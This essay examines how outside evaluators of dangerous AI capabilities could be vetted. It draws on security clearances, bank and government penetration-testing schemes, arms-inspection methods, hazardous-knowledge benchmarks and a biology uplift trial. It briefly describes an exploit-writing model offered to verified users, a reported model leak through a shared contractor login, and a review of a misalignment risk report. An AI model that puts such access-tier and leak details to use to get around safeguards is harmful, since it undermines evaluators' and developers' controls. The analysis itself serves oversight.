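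The Clipper Chip is a less comforting case from cryptography. It relied on a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack. To reassure critics, the government let five outside cryptographers study the cipher in 1993, and they reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut to break it. Many researchers were unpersuaded because they couldn't examine it themselves. The next year Matt Blaze, who was not on the panel, found a serious flaw in how the chip handed over information for the spare keys, which the panel's report had not covered.

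The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998. Academics soon found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but not on the complete cipher, so the cleared panel's verdict held up. Secrecy had still made that verdict hard for anyone else to believe, and it took an outsider to examine a question the panel had not yet answered.

### A public verdict on private evidence

METR, the private evaluator, tried a different arrangement in October 2026. It reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of its public risk report, and then published its own judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

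She might write that the company is probably right, but that the public report alone doesn't establish it. She might add that the withheld transcripts made the model look more helpful to an attacker than the published ones did.

Readers still couldn't see the transcripts, but they would know that the hidden evidence had made an outside reviewer more worried. They could reasonably give her verdict more weight than an anonymous statement that the model had passed, because she would have signed her name and criticised the company that gave her access.

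She would depend on the company to show her the right transcripts, and a cleared panel would depend on an agency in the same way. But the panel could publish an unclassified verdict, as JASON did on plutonium, and say how confident it was and whether the classified evidence had made it more or less worried. The agency would have to agree beforehand to let the panel publish its verdict, whether or not the agency liked it.

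## Can the dangerous material be protected without clearing the people?

One way to protect dangerous material is to show it only to a cleared panel. Another is to design the test so that few people ever handle the dangerous questions, answers, logins or unguarded model. Testers can replace the dangerous task with a harmless one and restrict what each person sees or takes home. A clearance adds nothing where these measures work completely, but they rarely do.

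### A virus trial with no dangerous virus

Hong and colleagues used harmless substitutes throughout a trial that put 153 novices in a laboratory and gave half of them AI models. The trial tested whether a model helps a beginner with reverse genetics, the technique of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Someone with bad intentions would use the technique to recreate a dangerous virus, but the novices made adeno-associated virus, which gene therapists use and which can't reproduce by itself. Adeno-associated virus is generally simpler to build than influenza, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

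The organisers also made sure the tasks didn't combine into a working procedure. Participants practised measuring tiny volumes of liquid, kept human cells alive through three rounds of growth, assembled loops of DNA, produced the virus, and measured the amount of an unrelated RNA. The materials for each task were unrelated to those for the next. For the virus, the organisers provided ready-made DNA.

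The participants, mostly undergraduates, came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 people had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 had the internet alone. The organisers wanted adults who could attend throughout, could follow written safety instructions in English, and had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They excluded anyone who couldn't complete the biosafety training or wouldn't follow the rules. The published criteria include no background check, and with these materials it is hard to see what one would have protected.

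The models are the exception, since they ran without safety classifiers. But participants could reach them only during sessions, on laptops and phones that the organisers supplied, while software recorded their use. The organisers also blocked email and messaging to keep outside help from spoiling the experiment, which also made it hard to take away a login or a transcript. A participant could still have asked a model about something much more dangerous than cell culture, and the organisers would have found out only from the records.

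Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better at cell culture, 69% to 55%, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had planned for success rates of 19% and 40% on the core tasks, so the trial was much too small for the lower rates that occurred. It had about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

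The result also comes from models that are now old. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND reanalysed the participants' conversations. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that 2026 models do better (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The reanalysis was presumably easier to arrange because the tasks, such as keeping cells alive, were harmless, so it mattered little who read the conversations.

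### Why cleared experts can't take the novices' place

A cleared virologist can already grow cells and assemble DNA, so she would succeed with or without a model, and the trial would show no uplift however good the model was. Testing experts is worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how much a model helps novices.

Some novices already hold clearances, since governments clear many accountants and guards with no laboratory experience. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot trial, recruited beginners from the staff of Los Alamos, where many employees hold clearances. Scaling this up would be difficult. Hong and colleagues needed 153 people who were free for four hours a day for eight weeks, and even that was too few. An agency would have to release at least that many employees for two months, and they would poorly represent the young amateurs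 that people worry about.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a post by one of its authors (METR, 2026). A good set of test questions costs a comparable amount. The author thinks the shortage is of people who can organise such trials, and that a clearance requirement would make it worse.

### Deciding which questions to publish

Most tests of dangerous knowledge are lists of questions, and whoever writes the list must decide how much of it to release. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released nearly all of their test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, because researchers elsewhere had no public test to use when trying to remove dangerous knowledge from models. The first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and later versions have 3,668.

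The team's questions covered what a person would need to know before learning the dangerous knowledge, topics close to it, or single components that do little harm alone. None asked for the dangerous knowledge itself. Experts then flagged anything they considered sensitive, and the team dropped it at once. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive material. Lawyers helped the team check the set against American export controls.

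This process removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept private and used to check the public ones. They tested two models before and after applying a method that removes hazardous knowledge, and each time the models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. This is decent evidence that publishable questions can stand in for unpublishable ones, but it is thin because it covers only two models, both modest even in 2024, and only multiple-choice questions. A low score probably means that a model lacks the knowledge to help, but Li and colleagues accept that a high score doesn't show it could combine that knowledge.

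SecureBio made the opposite decision in 2025 with its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about problems that come up in real virology laboratories. It kept the questions off the internet and shares them with AI developers and selected researchers. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists who took the test, on questions in their own specialities. Outsiders might want to examine the questions after comparing this with the result from Hong and colleagues, whose study included o3, but they can't.

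Scale AI also withheld the questions in DualChem, its chemistry benchmark, but did so to keep models from training on them. It published a paper, the subject areas and the models' scores. In *Introducing DualChem*, Sehwag (2026) reports that people with a bachelor's degree in chemistry got about 32% of the questions right alone and about 48% with a model's help. Government specialists advised on the benchmark's scope and on how to sort the questions into types. Sehwag gave FedScoop a rough idea of one question, which was how to synthesise a protein.

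Withholding a test set from publication keeps it from casual readers and out of the next model's training data, but the people who wrote and reviewed it can still see it, as can staff at each company that receives a copy. A popular private test could end up on the servers of a dozen organisations, and it would be only as secure as the least careful of them made it.

### Limiting what each person can see or carry away

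Charnock and colleagues borrow many of their safeguards from other industries that let auditors see secrets. Hurel and colleagues add a principle from computer security called "assume breach", which means planning as if an intruder will get in. The table shows what the main measures do.

| Measure | How it works | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split tasks | Each person writes or grades one stage | One person taking everything | Whoever puts the stages together |
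| Automatic grading | Software marks answers against a key | Graders reading hazardous answers | Whoever writes the key and checks the software |
| Secure room | People read on site, without phones or a network, sometimes with an escort | Copied files and photographs | Memory |
| Secure enclave | A sealed part of a computer runs the test and releases only agreed results | Each side seeing the other's secrets | Flaws in the sealed program |
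| Logging | The system records who did what, and when | Misuse that nobody ever notices | Misuse that looks like work, or that nobody checks in time |
| Expiring login | The account closes by itself when the job ends | Use of old accounts | Theft or sharing during the job |
| Contract | The evaluator accepts secrecy and rules of conduct | Careless sharing and honest misunderstandings | People who don't fear a lawsuit |

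Splitting a task among several people makes a complete leak less likely but a partial leak more likely. Suppose that a test has four stages and that each person has a 1% chance of leaking whatever they hold. If one person holds all four stages, the chance of a complete leak is 1%. If four people hold one stage each and act independently, the chance that all four leak is one in 100 million, but the chance that at least one does is nearly 4%. Splitting is an excellent choice if one stage is useless alone, but a bad one if most of the difficulty is in a single stage.

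It can also spoil the measurement. In the internet group of the laboratory trial, 55% succeeded at cell culture, 18% at DNA assembly and 12% at virus production. Someone who tested the three skills on separate people and multiplied the results would expect 1.2% to manage all three. In fact 6.6% did, more than five times as many. Participants who were good at one task tended to be good at the others, and nobody could attempt the virus without first succeeding with the cells. The same sum gives 2.0% for the AI group, so the tester would have ranked it ahead when it came out slightly behind. (With four successes against five, neither ranking means much.)

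Software can grade multiple-choice tests without anyone reading the model's answers. To score WMDP, it checks which of the four letters the model gives the highest probability. Long answers need an expert to write a marking guide and a second model to apply it. Someone then has to check the second model's marks, especially on the most alarming answers. Sehwag found that models' ratings of how dangerous a chemistry question was agreed only weakly with experts' ratings, so using a model to sort the outputs and show people only the mild ones would let dangerous ones through.

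A secure room makes it hard to steal material in bulk, since no one could memorise the 27,766 prompts and responses from Amazon's uplift study. But a trick for getting past a filter might be a single sentence, which a tester could remember after leaving.

Of all these measures, logging and expiring logins bear most directly on the reported leak of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's login. An expiry date would not have helped while the contract was running. A log might have, because regular use unrelated to cybersecurity is unusual for a security evaluator, but only if someone at the company had been reading it at the time.

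Enclaves are the most ambitious measure. The evaluator encrypts the questions, the developer encrypts the model, and the processor decrypts both only inside a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't inspect. The processor also produces a certificate showing which program ran. In principle, the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never gets the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that current versions need all parties online at once, and that such tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large computations. An enclave that releases only a score also prevents the evaluator from learning why a model failed, which is often the most useful thing to know.

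### Inspectors who may not see everything

Arms inspectors have worked on a harder version of this problem for decades, because their hosts may regard them as spies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The host can't refuse, but it can manage the inspectors' access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present. It may also make inspectors choose a sample of rooms at random instead of entering them all. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in some other way.

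Governments accepted inspections anywhere, including at military sites, because of managed access, and that was a real achievement. But managed access has been almost untested since, because by the mid-2020s no member had ever requested a challenge inspection. Inspectors have instead made routine visits to places that governments declare, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, some 72,000 tonnes. This did not establish that there were no undeclared weapons. In September 2017 the inspectors certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stock, and less than six months later someone used a nerve agent of Soviet design in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, but no member requested a challenge inspection.

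The idea had already failed in biology in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft inspection scheme for the Biological Weapons Convention that included protections for secrets. American officials thought the scheme would put commercial and defence information at risk without catching cheats.

Random selection would be easy to use in AI testing. Suppose Amazon had let a reviewer pick 50 of the 6,829 conversations in its study at random. If 5% of all the conversations were seriously hazardous, she would have had a 92% chance of seeing at least one of those. If 1% were, the chance would have been about 39%. She would have read less than 1% of the conversations, and the company couldn't have chosen which ones.

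Nuclear inspectors went further and tried to learn one fact and nothing else. A warhead's radiation can reveal its design, so the owner won't let a foreign inspector measure it, but the inspector wants proof that the object is a warhead. An information barrier is a sealed instrument that takes the measurement, checks it against agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium, and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002, and American scientists demonstrated one to Russian officials at Los Alamos in 2000. Britain and Norway later built a prototype together.

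The instruments worked, but no treaty has ever used one to confirm warheads, partly because of politics and partly because both sides must trust the same instrument. The host must be sure that it doesn't leak secrets, and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged the result, so each wants to be the last to examine it. Britain and Norway tried to solve this by designing the instrument jointly. An AI company and an evaluator who put a test inside an enclave would face the same dispute over the program.

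A second difficulty, which is worse for AI, is that a green light can only show the answer to a question both sides agreed on beforehand. That works for a threshold, such as whether a model solves more than half of a set of cyber tasks. But a biologist examining a new model also wants to find out whether it can do something nobody thought to ask about, and for that she has to read what it writes.

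### The people who are left

Filtering hazardous questions exposes people to them. At least the writer and the expert who objected had seen each of the 122 questions that Li and colleagues removed, and probably others had too. People also see the answer key, the marking guide and the sample of outputs used to check an automatic grader. These measures might cut the number of people who handle the worst material in a test from a couple of hundred to perhaps a dozen, but those people would know a great deal.

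Using substitutes also assumes that they predict the real thing, and the evidence for that is mixed. Scores on the public WMDP questions did track scores on the private ones. But high scores on virology questions led most experts and forecasters to expect much more uplift in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found. Their trial is also a substitute. The organisers supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, so novices may have looked more capable than they would be on their own. But the trial may also have made the models look weaker than they are, because participants had only four hours of training in how to use them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. According to the METR post, nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the danger.

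It also points out that the trial dealt with one danger, a novice learning laboratory skills. Testing whether a model can help a team of experts design a new weapon would be much harder. Expert teams are hard to recruit, and there is no established protocol to grade their work against. There is also no obvious harmless substitute for the task. Anthropic's STEM Fellows could have practised on a benign design problem, but a model might do well at that and badly at weapons, or the reverse. If the task is real and the model is good at it, the answer is itself dangerous, and at least one person has to read it to judge how well the model did.

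## How could the level of vetting be matched to the test?

Vetting for the people who have to read a model's dangerous answers can fall between a signed contract and a Top Secret clearance. Britain has long used such intermediate checks for the people it allows to attack government and bank computers. Since February 2026, AI companies have also been checking customers before relaxing a model's safeguards for them.

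### Vetting people who attack computers for a living

Penetration testers break into computer systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves companies to do this for public bodies and critical infrastructure through a scheme called CHECK. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires every tester to hold a professional title in security testing and at least a security check, the British clearance for regular access to Secret material. Team leaders need a more senior title, and customers can demand a higher clearance.

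The government's vetting office clears individual testers, while the NCSC approves their company after checking its finances and whether it or its officers have certain convictions. The customer then has to confirm that the testers' clearances are valid, because the NCSC doesn't sponsor all of them. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) warns customers not to treat membership as a guarantee, since the NCSC's background checks only assess the risk on the day they are made. The NCSC can exclude a company after such a check, and neither the guide nor the standard's staffing rules describes an appeal, though the company's agreement with the NCSC may.

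Those staffing rules don't mention nationality, but employers can be stricter than the scheme. One recruiter's advert, IT Jobs Watch's *Penetration Testers (Multiple Roles)*, opened its CHECK jobs only to "sole British nationals", which excludes dual nationals.

Banks are tested under a different scheme, CBEST, which the Bank of England and other financial regulators have used since 2014. The regulator asks a firm to undergo a test, and the firm hires one company to work out who might attack it and another to carry out a simulated attack on its live systems. The Bank accredits both companies, according to its *CBEST Implementation Guide*. CREST, a membership body for the cybersecurity industry, examines their senior staff and enforces a code of conduct. The guide's sections on accreditation and certified staff call for proven skill and don't mention a clearance.

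These testers learn things that would be valuable to thieves. Across 13 assessments, they found 469 tactics that worked, an average of 36 per firm, according to Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences*. British regulators apparently accept leaving that knowledge with people they control through exams, contracts and the threat of losing accreditation. None of these documents gives figures on testers who misused what they learned, so the schemes show that vetting at this level is workable but not that it prevents leaks.

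AI testing could also adopt CBEST's rule on reporting misconduct. A bank must report to CREST any testers who manipulate the process, and testers must tell the regulator if the bank hides weak systems from them, tips off its security team or presses them for a good result. Like banks, AI developers choose who tests them, so their evaluators would also benefit from having someone to report such problems to.

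CBEST's timetable is harder to copy. An assessment takes nine to twelve months on average, which is long enough to vet a new team member along the way. An AI evaluator may have only days with a model, so any vetting has to be finished before the developer gets in touch.

CBEST assessments also have to consider attacks by malicious insiders, and testers may use a real employee's profile to simulate such an attack. An AI developer could hire someone to pose as a dishonest evaluator and see how much she could take before anybody noticed. The developer would learn more about the security of its evaluation programme from this exercise than from counting its cleared staff.

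### Companies that vet their customers

OpenAI began its scheme for cybersecurity workers because its filters couldn't tell them from criminals. A request to find the flaws in some code might come from the programmer who wants to fix them or from someone planning a break-in. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) offered looser safeguards to people whose identity OpenAI had checked, and more permissive models by invitation only. By April the company was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for "clear, objective criteria" and automated checks, because OpenAI doesn't want its staff deciding case by case who deserves to defend themselves.

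OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the levels work in practice. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack on a published software flaw. It wrote the attack for an approved user but refused to aim it at a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, also built a tool to aim the attack at a live website.

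OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires a paid plan, proof of identity, an age of at least 18 and a physical security key, a small device the user needs to log in. A contractor's login reportedly gave an online forum access to Claude Mythos Preview. That login would have been harder to share if Anthropic had required its contractors to use such a key.

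Red is for organisations. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the verification company Persona first confirms that the business is genuine, and OpenAI then checks its eligibility and suitability. The conditions tighten as the models improve. Blue customers get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but they need Red to get fewer refusals from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires Red and a further approval.

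Applicants who fail have little recourse, because OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. This matters because the checks can go wrong. In 2026 OpenAI admitted a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue users and asked them to apply again under the current criteria. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a post on the company's forum, describes a user who held approval for more than a month, lost it through the error, and was told on reapplying that they were ineligible. The post is the only evidence for what happened to this user.

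Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program works in a similar way. Organisations apply once and choose which staff take part, while independent researchers can get only the lower tier, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Applicants describe their work and attest to their own security controls. Anthropic also keeps participants' data, with some exemptions, to look for misuse (*Real time cyber safeguards*).

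Neither company's identity check can show what an applicant intends. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the company doesn't expect its measures to prevent all misuse, and that it relies on them alongside its other safeguards. The number of people OpenAI has admitted doesn't show whether these measures work, because it doesn't show how many of those people did harm.

For biology, OpenAI vets institutions, asking each to describe itself and its planned use (OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*). GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life sciences research, became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026 (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026)), and laboratories at American universities have a separate route. During the preview, a member of staff read each request and considered, among other things,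 whether the organisation did legitimate research (OpenAI's *Request access*). In another programme, for selected institutions that want a less restricted service, OpenAI also considers their biosafety and security controls (OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*).

Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program as well as a cyber one. Liu writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that the two models differ only in that Mythos has more permissive safeguards for people the company has vetted.

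There is a good reason to require biologists, but not hackers, to apply through an institution. Many honest hackers work alone, but a biologist who does laboratory work usually has an employer with a biosafety officer and a stock of pathogens to account for. That employer knows her far better than an AI company could. The requirement disadvantages retired specialists and independent consultants, who have no institution to apply through and are the sort of people an evaluator hires for a week.

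These programmes also weaken the case for requiring every evaluator to have a security clearance. If a company will sell a verified customer a model that writes attacks, it is hard to see why an evaluator testing the same model with the same safeguards should need a Secret clearance. An evaluator needs a stricter check only if she gets something the customer doesn't.

### What the proposals add

In the RUSI taskforce's recommendations, Hurel and colleagues include security screening of staff to protect against model theft and vetting of outside evaluators to protect against weaponisation. They also suggest that developers tier access "depending on clearance or scope of evaluation". They don't specify what the screening should contain, so a developer could satisfy the recommendation with anything from a phone call to a previous employer to a full investigation.

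If a developer tiers access by security clearance, a cleared accountant gets more access than an uncleared virologist. For unclassified work, it is better to tier by scope, giving each tester only the questions and model access that their part of the test needs. This limits the damage that a dishonest tester or a stolen password can do.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a new association of evaluators, and the audit levels that Miles Brundage and others proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026 mainly address when readers should believe an outside evaluation. A reader can believe an evaluator's findings and still not trust the evaluator's staff to keep the transcripts secure. *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that nobody agrees on the minimum access an evaluator needs, which is a problem for vetting too. Until developers settle that, two of them could give evaluators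 different access for the same job and reasonably require different checks.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Federal agencies already investigate the background of everyone they employ, so these evaluators would have some vetting even if the law didn't require it. Developers would also no longer choose who tests their models. But government evaluators would still need officials' permission to publish, and the private evaluators who do much of the outside testing would be no better vetted than before. To give private evaluators an FBI records check, Congress would probably have to create one, as it did in 2002 for laboratory staff who handle pathogens.

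### Six jobs and the lightest check for each

American agencies are supposed to grade how risky and sensitive a job is before they vet the person. They do this with a common system, under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024). The table grades six AI testing jobs in a similar way. "Unguarded" means that the developer has removed the model's safeguards.

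| Job | What the check has to prevent | Lightest check that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a released model on a public benchmark | Nothing that any member of the public couldn't do | None |
| Volunteering for an uplift trial with harmless tasks and an unguarded model | Someone using a session to ask about a real weapon | Proof of identity, with supervised and logged sessions |
| Running cyber tests on an unguarded model | A shared login, or attacks on real systems | Verified identity and employer, a professional qualification and a physical security key |
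| Questioning an unguarded model about pathogens and grading its answers | An expert leaving with help that the public model refuses | A government records check, and a suitability assessment by whoever hires the expert |
| Keeping the answer key and all the scores for a biology test | One person taking everything | The same two checks, repeated regularly, and a colleague's approval for every copy |
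| Writing nuclear weapons questions from classified design information | Disclosure of Restricted Data | An L or Q clearance, as the law already requires |

The cyber job gets a lighter check than the pathogen job mainly because verified customers can already buy something close to the same access. That reason doesn't apply when a test might uncover an unknown weakness in encryption that everybody uses, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests did in late 2026. Those testers have something no customer can buy, so the records check and suitability assessment would suit them better. A clearance might also suit them if the government classifies the findings, but most of them would have to hold one already.

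The person who keeps the answer key gets stricter treatment, even though she never has to use the model, because she has all the answers and they stay useful to a thief for longer. Requiring a colleague to approve each copy protects the key better than a deeper investigation would, since it also guards against a keeper who was honest when she was hired but later became dishonest.

### Should volunteers face a records check?

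The table admits volunteers with proof of identity, and there is a serious argument that this is too lenient. Open recruitment gives an impostor an easy way to reach a model without safeguards, and little is lost by turning volunteers away. A security check might also deter an impostor who would have passed it, because she would have to give the government her fingerprints.

The low rate of refusals favours lenient vetting. If the FBI's check refused novices as rarely as it refuses laboratory staff, checking all 153 in the virus trial by Hong and colleagues would be expected to turn away fewer than one. The rate may well be higher among strangers who answer an advert than among scientists already screened by their employers, but most of those refused would have old convictions or the wrong visa. The organisers were also already recording how the novices used the models.

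The level of vetting should depend on the task. When the task is harmless and the organisers supervise the sessions, checking identity is enough. But in Amazon's study, volunteers took part in the dangerous work, and a records check would be a modest burden for the organisers, who could run it while they checked people's schooling.

### Should biology experts need a clearance?

The hardest vetting level to assign in the table is the one for an expert who asks a model without safeguards to help design a dangerous agent. She may be one of the few people able to carry out the model's suggestions. A records check would miss debts or a grudge, which a clearance investigator would ask about. If the model produced a working design, one disloyal grader could do more harm than a spy with many ordinary secrets.

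The clearance process failed with Bruce Ivins because nobody followed up on what investigators already knew about him. Requiring clearance would also exclude most foreign experts, however honest, including some of the protein designers most likely to notice that a model's strange answer was a good one. Without them, a panel could pass a dangerous model as safe.

The combination in the table is meant to keep the useful part of a clearance investigation, in which someone asks former colleagues and supervisors what the person is like. The employer would do the asking, as universities must for staff who handle the most dangerous pathogens. The assessments could be as uneven as they are under the pathogen rules, so the requirement would have little effect unless an outside body inspected them.

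This judgement depends on how good the models are. Anthropic's STEM Fellows got only marginally feasible plans out of Claude Mythos 5.1. If a later model's designs were likely to work, there would be a stronger case both for clearances and for showing the answers to three people in a locked room instead of thirty. Limiting the number of people would probably protect more than clearances would.

### Who runs it, who pays and how long it takes

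No one body can do all of this well. Only the government can search its files on terrorism and espionage, so it has to run the records check. A professional body such as CREST could examine testers' skills, and the evaluator's organisation knows its staff best. The developer should control the accounts, security keys and logs, and confirm that each person's approval is current, but it should not decide who gets approved.

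Vetting would cost relatively little. Even at the American price of a Secret-level investigation, which is more thorough than a records check, vetting 2,000 evaluators would cost $910,000, less than half the cost of the virus trial. Monitoring their records afterwards would add at most $190,000 a year. The harder question is who should pay. CHECK charges no membership fee, but companies and testers bear the cost of the certificates and professional titles it requires, according to The Cyber Scheme, which runs some of the exams. A consultancy can pass that cost on to its customers more easily than a nonprofit that tests models for the public benefit. Developers could instead pay into a common fund in proportion to their size. If they paid for each tester separately, they could delay payment for a tester they disliked.

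Testing can start quickly only if people are vetted in advance. Laboratory staff keep their FBI approval for three years, and an evaluator's approval could last as long and be valid with every developer. Two weeks would be a reasonable limit for deciding on a new approval, since federal agencies' preliminary determinations at the moderate level take less than that on average. The need for some experts, such as a specialist in one plant toxin, will still not be foreseen. While they wait for approval, they could grade answers in a secure room under supervision, without their own login.

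Foreigners should qualify on the same terms as citizens, unless they fall into categories like those that already bar people from access to pathogens. However, a domestic records check will find little about someone who arrived last year. *Employment screening* (2023), advice for employers from Britain's protective-security agency, NPSA, includes a guide to obtaining overseas criminal record checks, and references from former laboratories would provide more information. Neither works well for a person whose home government is hostile or keeps poor records. The fair response is to supervise her more closely, because refusing her would treat the missing records as evidence against her.

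### Refusals, and the problem of critics

An evaluator needs better protection than Daybreak gives, because a customer whom OpenAI turns down loses only the use of a product, while an evaluator whom a vetting body turns down may lose her occupation, and the public may lose a test. The evaluator should be told the reason unless that would expose an investigation, have a chance to correct the record, and be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. Successful appeals under the pathogen rules showed that mistakes are common enough to justify these protections.

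A developer could also misuse a loose vetting rule to exclude people who have embarrassed it. Existing schemes contain wording that would allow this. The NCSC's background checks on CHECK companies may consider "potential reputational impact" on the NCSC. OpenAI weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. These criteria may be reasonable for a government agency lending out its name or a company choosing customers, but a developer could use either one to reject an evaluator whose last report was damning.

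The pathogen rules avoid most of this by giving the government a list of disqualifying facts. A vetting rule for evaluators could use a similar list and make it public, much as the Federation of American Scientists has proposed that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. The suitability assessment can't be reduced to a list, which is a good reason to have the evaluator's employer do it without involving the developer.

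Developers can fairly object to accepting everyone on a register. An evaluator might also work for a rival, and even one with no criminal record could pass the developer's training methods to it. A developer should be able to raise such a conflict of interest openly, and the evaluator should be able to dispute it before a body like CREST.

None of this would oblige a company to give a critic access. American developers grant access voluntarily, and a bank in the CBEST scheme can also choose among the accredited firms. A published list of grounds for refusal would stop a developer from rejecting a critic for her conclusions and calling it a security decision, but only a law, or a regulator that picked the evaluators, could make the developer accept her.
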